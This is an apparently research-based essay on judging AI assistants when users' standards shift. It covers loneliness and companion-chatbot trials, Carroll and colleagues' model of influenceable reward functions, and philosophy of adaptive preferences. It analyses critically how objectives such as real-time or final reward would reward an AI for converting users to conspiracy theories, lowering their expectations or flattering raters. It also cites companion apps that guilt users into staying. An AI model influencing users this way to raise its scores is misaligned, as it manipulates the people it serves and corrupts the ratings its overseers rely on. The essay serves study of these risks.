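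That comparison can't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. The people who had one session are the closest to a low-exposure group, but people were not randomly assigned to the trials. People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended up about as well as the single-session group, and those who argued about policy ended up slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. If the groups were comparable, the emotional conversations did no harm, but people might have gained more from talking about something else.

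### Could growing attachment be harmless?

Couples who have been together for years are often less excited by each other and more attached, and this isn't usually seen as a problem. Kirk and colleagues accept the comparison with AI use but think the AI case is different, because people felt less understood over time and their health didn't improve. The first reason isn't decisive, because a user may feel less understood after correctly noticing that the model never understood her very well. The second is more worrying, though even a good friendship would have little time to improve anyone's health in ten minutes a day for four weeks.

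De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that attachment to an AI can be beneficial. In attachment theory, distress at separation is a normal part of any close bond. A good bond also serves as a "secure base" that gives a person the confidence to go out and do things. An auditor could therefore check whether attached users see their friends more often or less, and whether they take on things they used to avoid. De Freitas says the evidence that AI companions provide a secure base is still tentative.

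Some attachment is clearly harmful. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Someone who stays another ten minutes out of guilt will look like an attached user in the company's records, so auditors should read the conversations as well as time them.

A paid trial can't establish how strongly people want to use an AI. Kirk's participants earned £12 an hour and a bonus for each completed week, so their attendance doesn't show who would have come back unpaid, or whose use would have grown from ten minutes to three hours. A trial of the general population may also miss serious harm to a few vulnerable people, and four weeks is too short to show whether an AI gradually takes the place of friends.

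### A year with AI companions

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing. The same was true of using chatbots for companionship and of telling them personal things.

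These links were small. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average had wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued heavy use. Early use had no significant direct link to later wellbeing. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing and seemed to explain much of the connection.

The study can't show that the companions caused any of this. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. A user who moved to a new city during the year might have seen fewer people, felt worse and turned to a chatbot for company. Almost two thirds of the original group were also missing from the second survey, and heavy users were especially likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for this statistically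 but acknowledge that a correction can't remove every bias.

A larger survey had a similar result and the same weakness. Researchers questioned more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that heavier chatbot use went with greater loneliness, according to 404 Media, a technology news site.

### Trials with conflicting results

Randomised trials of AI and loneliness have produced results that seem to conflict, partly because they compare AI with different things.

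The clearest benefit appears when people who use a system are compared with people who don't. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion app became less lonely, felt more connected to their university and had better wellbeing than students without it (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Proactive Mental Health*). Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the app, and De Freitas, who is also an author, holds shares in the company, but researchers without such ties led the recruitment and data collection. Students given an app may also report feeling better partly because they expect it to help.

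The benefit is harder to find when the comparison group is also given an activity. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. They found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships, but the measure didn't separate good effects from bad ones.

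UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have retained earlier conversations.

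An earlier study by De Freitas and others found that an AI companion relieved loneliness better than journaling and about as well as talking to a stranger. This is consistent with the result above because the study measured how lonely people felt in the moment. The relief came back each day for a week without building up, so people could feel better after every chat and still be just as lonely at the end of two weeks.

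Results for older adults are less certain. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that, among 291 older people living alone, frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. In another study, 50 older people with chronic pain used a voice assistant twice a day for twelve weeks, and loneliness fell in the group with the fuller routine. But *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, which pooled three randomised trials with 190 people in total, found no significant effect. Its estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a very large benefit or a very large harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review covering users more generally, rates the evidence as stronger for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for companions.

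### Taking the assistant away

Most of these trials gave people an AI, but a company whose assistant already has millions of users can learn more by taking it away from some users for a while.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The one-day group made the comparison fairer, because everyone in both groups had agreed to go without AI and had done so. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16, though only 442 people answered that survey.

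Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the effect probably didn't come only from losing a companion. During the two weeks, they saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. The time they spent working didn't change significantly. The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which a trial with new users could easily miss.

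Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. A company that asked only its Sunday question might have concluded that its assistant made no difference. However, everyone knew which group they were in, and people who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have answered accordingly. The trial also left out people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most attached to it.

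### How much people change their minds anyway

People often change their answers about what they want without any influence from an assistant. An auditor who finds that users want different things after a month with one can't conclude from this alone that the assistant influenced them.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how long they had been waiting. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the repeated pairs changed 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was harder.

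The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the trend was weak. The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for those for whom both were stable. For the unstable group, models trained on one session's choices usually got worse at predicting later ones.

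Some people came to rely on fewer of the patients' features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought mattered most. Keswani and colleagues point out that you can't tell which from the choices alone, although a designer would want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore fatigue. It would help to ask people for their reasons, and to compare how consistently they answer repeated questions within a session and a month apart. If a user contradicts herself as often in one afternoon as she does over a month, her answers are probably just noisy.

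### Rising standards for AI itself

People's standards for AI also seem to rise as AI gets better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. A voter can choose one answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. All the votes were on pairs of models that hadn't changed.

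About 17% of all votes over the period were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase remained when the researchers compared voters with their own earlier votes, and newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. Harder questions and changes to the website didn't explain it. Across the whole site, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the start, even though the models had become much better, which looks very much like the hedonic treadmill.

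Chen and colleagues can't prove that better AI raised voters' standards, because model quality rose almost exactly in step with the calendar. Voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes. But their choices between two answers were more stable, and the stronger model won as large a share of the decisive votes at the end of 2024 as at the beginning. A company could avoid some of the drift by asking users for comparisons, though comparisons made after one conversation would still favour a friendly version of the system whose appeal soon fades.

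Another solution is for the company to save some replies from launch and mix them, unlabelled, into later tests. If users come to rate the old replies lower, their standards have probably risen; if they rate them higher, their standards may have fallen, perhaps because using the assistant has lowered their expectations. Showing the same replies to people who hardly use the assistant would help to separate its influence from other changes. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' votes. When they subtracted it, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

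The table sets out what an auditor might conclude from such a trial.

| Pattern over time | Diagnosis it supports | What to check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking falls, while usefulness and wellbeing stay the same | Novelty is wearing off | Whether people now use the liking scale differently |
| Liking falls and wanting rises, with no gain in wellbeing | Possible dependency | Whether people return unpaid, and whether the rise is only sadness at the end of the trial |
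| Wanting and wellbeing rise, and users see friends as often as before | Attachment that may be benign | Whether wellbeing rose just as much in the low-exposure group |
| Mood improves after each conversation, but loneliness over the month doesn't | Temporary relief | Whether a longer trial or a different comparison group shows a lasting benefit |
| Loneliness falls when users stop using the assistant | The assistant was displacing human contact | Whether users saw more people, and whether they expected the break to help |
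| Ratings of new and saved replies fall together | Users' standards have risen | Whether the low-exposure group has changed as much |
| Ratings of new and saved replies rise together | Users' standards have fallen, or they use the scale more generously | Whether only regular users have changed, and what the assistant told them |
| Ratings of new replies fall, but those of saved replies don't | The assistant has got worse | Whether users are now asking harder questions |
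| Answers change as often within a session as between sessions | Noise | Whether the questions are unusually hard |
| Answers change more between sessions than within one | A real change in preferences | The user's reasons, and whether people without the assistant changed too |

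## Choosing whose standard counts when people change

A trial can show that the assistant changed what users want. The auditor then has to decide whether to judge the assistant by users' old standards, their new ones or some others.

Suppose a user takes a job on the assistant's advice that leaves her little time for her friends, and her conditions fall permanently from 7 to 5. Her reference point starts at 7 and moves a fifth of the way towards her conditions each week. As in the earlier model, her satisfaction is her conditions minus her reference point. By the standard she held at the start, she is 2 points short every week, or 20 points over ten weeks. By the standard she holds each week, the shortfall shrinks from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28 and so on, for a total of about 8.9. After ten weeks her reference point is about 5.2, and by that standard her total shortfall for the whole period is only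 about 2.1 points.

The same thing happens when conditions improve. If hers rise from 5 to 7, she gains 20 points by her first standard, about 8.9 by each week's standard and about 2.1 by her last. A company will therefore look best if it judges a harmful assistant by its users' latest standards and a beneficial one by their earliest.

An auditor could also use the standards the user would have had without the assistant. Suppose her closest friend was about to move away anyway, which would have lowered her conditions to 6. Her reference point would then have drifted towards 6, and her ten weeks at 5 would fall about 14.5 points short of it in total. Or the auditor could use what she would consider reasonable if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them calmly. If that is 8, the shortfall is 30 points, although 10 of those come from a gap that existed before she changed jobs.

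Some of this disagreement disappears if the auditor asks for a comparison of the two lives. By the user's final standard, ten weeks at 5 score −2.1, but ten weeks at 7 would have scored about +17.9. The difference is 20 points, the same as by her first standard, because the auditor subtracts the same reference point from both lives. The loss looks small only when the auditor judges each life by the standard the user would develop while living it. But the user may no longer remember what life at 7 was like. The comparison also stops helping if she comes to want different things, rather than more or less of the same thing. After a year in the new job, for example, she may sincerely prefer an empty evening to one with friends.

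### A model in which standards change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function. The new model has five parts:

- S, the situations that can arise.
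- A, the actions the AI can take.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, includes everything about the person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- T, the probabilities of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- R, a separate reward function for each θ.

A person in one cognitive state can rate what the AI does when they are in another, much as a sober person has views on what their friends should let them do when drunk.

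In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his old self. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state Bob could reach. His original self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.

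The model defines influence by comparison with the natural reward evolution, which gives the probability of each path a person's cognitive state could take if the system never acted. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so an assistant that shortens a user's commute has influenced her, because she gets used to getting home early.

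It isn't obvious that getting used to something should count as a change of reward function. Carroll and colleagues think it is debatable whether the reward function changes when, for example, someone doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten it. They leave the decision to the designer, but point out that current methods for learning rewards mix moods, appetites and beliefs with preferences anyway.

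Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer can't avoid the problem by treating Bob's state of mind as part of the situation and using a single reward function for both Bobs. That function may score each moment by the Bob of that moment, which is only one of the possible answers. Otherwise, the engineer still has to decide which Bob's ratings it should contain.

### The present, final and initial selves

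Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the formulas below, R(θ, t) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what the AI does at step t. The steps run from 0 to H − 1, and θ(t) is the person's actual cognitive state at step t.

The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the person's standards at that step:

Σ R(θ(t), t)

The argument for this objective is that the person living through a moment should judge it. A company that adds up its users' Sunday ratings roughly follows this objective, as does a recommender system whose developers train it to maximize clicks over time. Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone scores 10 × 10 = 100. Converting him scores −100 in the first step and 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Conversion already scores higher over three steps. For a user who adapts, lowering her expectations by a point raises the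 total as much as improving her conditions by a point, as in the earlier model.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result on the grounds that nine good steps outweigh one bad one. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes one Bob's points are worth as much as the other's. If the original Bob raised his objection to −1,000 to protect himself, the converted Bob could raise his approval to match, and neither would have a reason to stop.

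They also describe a case in which both versions of a person want the system to do nothing. The original version rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the altered version rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing the person until the last step and then leaving them alone scores 185. The altered version differs only in rating both options 20 points higher, as a user who had rescaled would.

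Another option is to let the person judge everything in hindsight. The *final reward* objective uses the cognitive state they end up in:

Σ R(θ(H), t)

People often understand an experience better afterwards, and a patient who hated physiotherapy may be glad of it once she can walk. But this objective also gives the AI full credit for any change of mind it causes. Even if there is only one step, the AI scores higher by converting Bob, because he then rates that step +100 in hindsight rather than +10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

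Final reward gives especially bad results when people adapt. Lowering the user's reference point by one just before the end of the tenth week adds 10 points, because it makes all ten weeks look better. Improving her conditions by one point for the whole period adds only about 1.1, because she is used to the improvement by the time she judges it. The score would also go up if the assistant made her life worse in the last four weeks. An extra point of conditions in week ten adds one point to the total, but it also raises her final reference point by 0.2, which takes 0.2 off each of the ten weeks, or two points in all.

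The *initial reward* objective keeps to the standards the person started with:

Σ R(θ(0), t)

Since later changes of mind don't count, the AI seems to have no reason to cause them. Converting the original Bob scores −1,000 over ten steps, so the best policy is to leave him alone. The user's assistant gains nothing by lowering her expectations, but it gains 10 points over ten weeks for each point by which it improves her conditions.

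But this objective locks in old standards. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives and later drifts away from those beliefs, the best policy under this objective is to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another of their examples, developers train a therapy chatbot on what Charlie wants at the start. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Asking Charlie again every year might not help, because the chatbot may have persuaded him to keep approving of them.

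An assistant pursuing the objective can also change people in ways that make them miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate his life at −10 at every step. By Derek's initial standards, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep him at it for as long as possible. By his final standards, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, because his old ambition comes back and he looks back on his years of misery with approval.

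The *myopic reward* objective looks at only one step and scores it by the person's present standards:

R(θ(t), t)

An AI that ignores the future gains nothing by changing how people will rate it later. It leaves the original Bob alone, but if it meets a converted Bob, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. It also encourages Derek, who wants to be a poet when asked. In the ten-week example, it gains nothing from lowering next week's expectations, but it still gains if a discouraging message lowers expectations before this Sunday's rating. It also places no value on benefits that arrive later.

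A user may want different things from an assistant at different times. In Carroll and colleagues' opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant should refuse by her initial standards but order the burger by her present ones. If its developers trained it to optimize her future satisfaction, it may do best by easing her worries about her health until she enjoys burgers without guilt.

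As Keswani and colleagues pointed out about the kidney choices, a changed answer alone doesn't show whether someone has reconsidered or is just tired. None of the formulas so far accounts for why a person like Alice changed her mind.

### The self there would have been without the AI

People's standards also change without AI's influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) mentions cultural drift, generational change and sudden shifts in circumstances. It argues that developers ignore such change both when they choose one permanent set of values and when they personalize an assistant to whatever the user seems to want now.

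The *natural shifts reward* objective lets standards change, but only as they would have changed in the AI's absence:

Σ Σ P(θ(t) = θ | no action) · R(θ, t)

The inner sum covers every cognitive state the person might have been in at step t without the AI, weighted by its probability. Bob would have stayed as he was, so the system leaves him alone. With a user who adapts, the assistant is rewarded for improving her life but not for lowering her hopes. If she would have come to want a quieter life anyway, the standards it uses change to match. However, the objective doesn't reward helping people improve their standards beyond what they would have managed alone, which is much of the point of a therapist or a teacher. It also gives the wrong result for Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the assistant and never tested it, so by his natural standards the best policy is to make him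 a poet.

To prevent this, a designer can forbid influence. The *constrained real-time reward* objective goes back to scoring each step by the person's current standards, but it allows only policies under which those standards develop exactly as they would have without the AI:

Σ R(θ(t), t), subject to P(path of θ | policy) = P(path of θ | no action)

Bob and Derek are both safe, because the system leaves them alone. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only policy the constraint allows. In the ten-week model, the user gets used to any improvement, so the constraint would rule out a shorter commute unless it came in the last week.

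An assistant that could also change her expectations directly could satisfy the constraint another way, by giving her the shorter commute and then talking her out of getting used to it each week. If her conditions rose from 5 to 7, the assistant would have to lower her reference point by 0.4 every week to keep it at 5. She would report 2 extra points of satisfaction every week, and by the formal definition the assistant would not have influenced her at all. The constraint applies only to the standards people end up with, so it doesn't prevent persuasion that keeps those standards where they were.

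Both objectives depend on knowing what would have happened without the AI. For a new product, the company can find out by giving it to some people and not to others. But once nearly everyone uses the assistant, a person without it still lives among people who have it. Her friends may arrange their evenings through it, and her employer may expect her to do as much work as people who use it. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks shows how they lived without it while others still used it, but not what they would have wanted if nobody had ever had it.

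A user who relies on the assistant and has stopped keeping up with her friends might have a bad month if she lost access to it. The company could then cite that month as proof of how much good the assistant does. To measure the harm, the company would have to compare her with someone who never lost touch with her friends.

Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some kinds of content have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that these researchers have used, including chronological posts, random recommendations, another company's algorithm and no platform at all. Each gives a different meaning to "without the system". Carroll and colleagues admit that their own choice of default is somewhat arbitrary in one example, but they still think the concept helps in analysing a system. They also think that a designer who can't say what inaction would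 mean should be especially careful about influence.

### An idealized self

A designer who trusts none of these selves can choose one cognitive state, θ*, and judge everything by it. This is the *privileged reward* objective:

Σ R(θ*, t)

Choosing whose standard counts gives good results if the designer chooses well. Carroll and colleagues mention two philosophical proposals for whom to choose. An "ideal observer" is impartial, calm and fully informed. "Coherent extrapolated volition", proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky's proposal is about humanity as a whole, but the same idea can apply to a single person.

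Nobody can interview the ideal user, so an engineer would have to infer what that user wants from the actual user's ratings, and would need to know which ratings are mistakes. There is also more than one way to idealize a user. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and argues that it is unclear which layer should have authority. A user may want to watch another video tonight, read more this year and be a more patient mother in general. A designer who favours her most abstract aims could end up with an assistant that never lets her relax.

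Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows that ratings and probabilities alone can't always pick out the right self. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she would rate at −100, or leave her alone, which she would rate at +10. After exercising, she is full of energy and wishes the trainer would nudge her whenever she is tired. She now rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and not to convert Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings and probabilities must treat them alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. The cases differ in facts the model leaves out, such as whether conspiracy theories are true and whether exercise is good for people.

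### Requiring every self to approve

The last objective avoids choosing between selves. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU(θ, policy) ≥ EU(θ, no action), for every θ in Θ

EU is the expected total of the ratings that a person in state θ would give. Several policies may pass, so the *ParetoUD* objective picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one self's standards and at least as good by all the others'.

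For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worse than either career. The AI may therefore encourage Taylor towards either one.

In the ten-week model, improving the user's conditions also passes the test, because someone used to 5 and someone used to 7 both prefer more to less. The system gains nothing by lowering her expectations without changing her life, because her score stays the same under each fixed standard. But this doesn't fail the test either, so the designer would need a separate rule to prevent it.

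The test causes problems when standards disagree about what is better. The original Bob would veto any conspiracy theory, so the system does nothing. The tired Diana would veto any nudge, so she stays on the couch. An assistant might be able to help a lonely user see her friends, but if she could also become someone who prefers to be alone, that possible self would object. The objection counts even if she never becomes that person, because the test includes every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the more possible selves can object, and the less it may do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, the developer should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

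The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob before his conversion, Derek before he becomes a poet, and the user in the ten-week model.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | A user who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Lowering her expectations pays as well as improving her life |
| Final reward | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | Lowering her expectations just before the end pays best |
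| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Improve her life by the standards she had at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Improve her life by the standards she would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Refuse lasting improvements, or stop her getting used to them |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Please her this week |
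| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Improve her life by one fixed standard |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Make only the improvements that every self would accept |

### Parfit, Pettigrew and Paul

Carroll and colleagues adapted the reluctant poet from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the philosopher Derek Parfit asks how much a person's past and future desires should matter now. The book discusses the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. This theory is close to the initial reward objective if the AI starts again from the person's current aims each time it plans. On the self-interest theory, people should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if they don't want to now. Parfit doubted that anyone could stand outside time and judge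 a life as a whole, because people always judge at some particular time.

Parfit also distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. Someone who wants to swim tomorrow usually wants it only if they will still feel like it tomorrow. A young man who wants above all to be a poet may want it whatever he feels later. Yet if he has lost all interest in poetry by fifty, it is hard to believe that he must write it for the sake of his younger self. This counts against judging a whole life by its earliest standards. Future desires seem to matter more than past ones, which is why people in their twenties pay into pensions. But an AI can create the future desires that it then satisfies, so counting them gives it a reason to create desires that are easy to satisfy.

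The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know beforehand what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. If Paul is right, asking users for permission at the start won't settle whether an assistant may change them deeply, because they don't know what they are agreeing to. Most of an assistant's effects are smaller, though, and users can often try a change for a week and go back.

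Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, thinks such choices can be rational. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes taking a weighted average of what the different selves value. If the original and converted Bob get equal weight, showing him a conspiracy theory has an average value of 0 at each step and leaving him alone has an average value of −45, so the system should convert him. Leaving him alone is better only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. Diana has the same numbers, so anyone who wants the AI to nudge her but not to convert Bob must use different weights for the two of them and justify the difference with something outside the model.

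Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's framework as significant progress, but they aren't sure how to choose the weights. A person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may end up with an inconsistent plan. It is also unclear whether the weights are separate from the values, since Bob's −100 may already include his opinion of the man he would become. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul didn't find Pettigrew's proposal convincing.

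Paul and Pettigrew have also proposed tests for nudges by governments and companies. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge it afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a nudge may pass this test by manipulating that judgment. The tenant whose assistant talks her out of wanting a better flat may well say afterwards that she is happier for it. Pettigrew's stricter test requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it, which protects the tenant if she would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues say their own requirement generalizes this test to an AI's whole policy over many steps.

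### Helping without a theory of the best outcome

Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no correct objective for people who change. A designer must either act only where the benefit is unambiguous, and so do very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. They are cautiously optimistic, though, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose standards count. For example, Alice's friends could remind her why she gave up burgers and then let her order one. They compare this to voting, since people hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining preferences meets every reasonable requirement.

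Whether help is acceptable often depends on how a person changes as well as on the result. The tenant might not mind coming to want less, but she might strongly object if her assistant had talked her into it to improve its score. The model can represent this preference only indirectly, through her ratings of the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can rate the move from one set of standards to another.

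Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align a general-purpose assistant with standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on, rather than with the preferences a person has at any one time. A good assistant would tell the tenant honestly what flats cost and help her look for one, even if nobody could say which future version of her should judge the result. But people's idea of a good assistant can change too. If they get used to assistants that steer them, they may come to see steering as part of an assistant's job.

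## Judging when contentment hides a loss

One user saw her friends every week before she got the assistant. Now she talks to it most evenings and sees her friends about once a month. At first she minded, and her Sunday rating fell from 7 to 5. Then it rose back to 7, and when the company asks, she says she likes things as they are. An auditor could record this as a recovery, or as a loss she has stopped reporting.

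### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox can't reach the ripe grapes at the top of a trellis, so he declares them too green. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to what is available. He was criticizing the version of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. Under this theory, fencing off the grapes would be no loss to the fox, because he already thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify the fence. And if people's wants adapt without limit, every policy will satisfy them in the end, so the theory can't be used to choose between policies.

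Elster contrasts the fox with people who plan their own characters. A Stoic or a Buddhist may decide to want less and work at it for years, knowing what they are doing and why. The fox's wants change through a process he neither notices nor controls.

By this test, the user's contentment is acceptable if she found weekly dinners exhausting and set out to enjoy quiet evenings, but suspect if her taste for company faded as the visits got rarer. The test works less well when someone else influences the change. For example, if the assistant filled the evenings when she used to go out, and then remarked that most adults see their friends about once a month, she may sincerely remember the result as her own decision.

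Adaptive preferences are harder to detect than hedonic adaptation. Suppose a user who now sees her friends monthly would at first have rated that life at 5 and a life with weekly visits at 7. If only her feelings adapt, she may later rate the monthly life at 7 and the weekly one at 9, so she is content but would still choose to see her friends more. If her preference has adapted, she may rate the monthly life at 7 and the weekly one at 6. When asked on Sunday how satisfied she is, she answers 7 in both cases. An auditor can tell the two apart by asking which life she would rather have. But if she picks the monthly one, that answer alone won't show whether she deliberately learned to want less, like a Stoic, or persuaded herself that what she couldn't have wasn't worth having, like the fox with the grapes.

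*The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) describes a person who ranks every possible basket of goods in the same order in two different years but gets less pleasure from each in the second. If she has a higher-ranked basket in the second year, she can be better off by her own ranking but less happy.

### Sen's contented poor

Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his life because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen thinks nobody could believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy. He thinks happiness is worth having, but that it can't be the only thing that makes a life go well.

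Desires are no better a guide. People whose lives have gone badly often don't dare to want what luckier people want readily, and they avoid disappointment by wanting only what they expect to get. Sen distinguishes both happiness and desire from valuing, which involves reflection. A person can coherently say that she still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. The company could therefore ask the user whether she thinks friendship matters and whether her life has enough of it. She might answer yes to the first question and no to the second, even if her rating of 7 is truthful.

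The best-known evidence comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where a public health institute surveyed widows and widowers in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) repeats figures that Sen had published. Of the widowers, 45.6% ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows were especially deprived in health and nutrition.

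The survey asked about health, so the answers could be wrong in a way that a satisfaction rating can't. It doesn't show why the widows answered as they did. They may have grown used to feeling weak, or they may have kept the word "ill" for something worse, which would be rescaling. They may also have thought it wasn't a widow's place to complain. Course notes from Pomona College record a student's suggestion that the women had other priorities and weren't mistaken about what their bodies needed. In each case, a government that relied on the answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers.

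Putting others first doesn't remove a person's own deprivation. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) distinguishes a person's wellbeing from her agency, meaning her success in pursuing whatever goals she has. A mother who eats less so that her children can eat more may be achieving what she wants, but she is still undernourished. Sen also uses evidence that doesn't depend on asking people how they feel, such as the ratio of women to men. India had 0.93 women for every man, compared with 1.02 in Africa. At the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women.

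Contentment can also cause the next loss. Sen treats a household as a group of people who gain by cooperating but must bargain over who gets what. He argues that a member who places less value on her own wellbeing tends to get a worse deal. Similarly, because the user has told her friends she doesn't mind missing dinner, they may choose an evening that suits the people who would be sorry to miss it.

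### Capabilities

Sen proposed judging a standard of living by what people can do and be. He uses "functionings" for what a person achieves, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life, and "capabilities" for the ability to achieve them. Possessions are only a means to these. In one of his examples, the richer of two poor people has more food but is more undernourished, because he has a parasite and burns energy faster. What a person needs to own also varies by place. Adam Smith had observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom.

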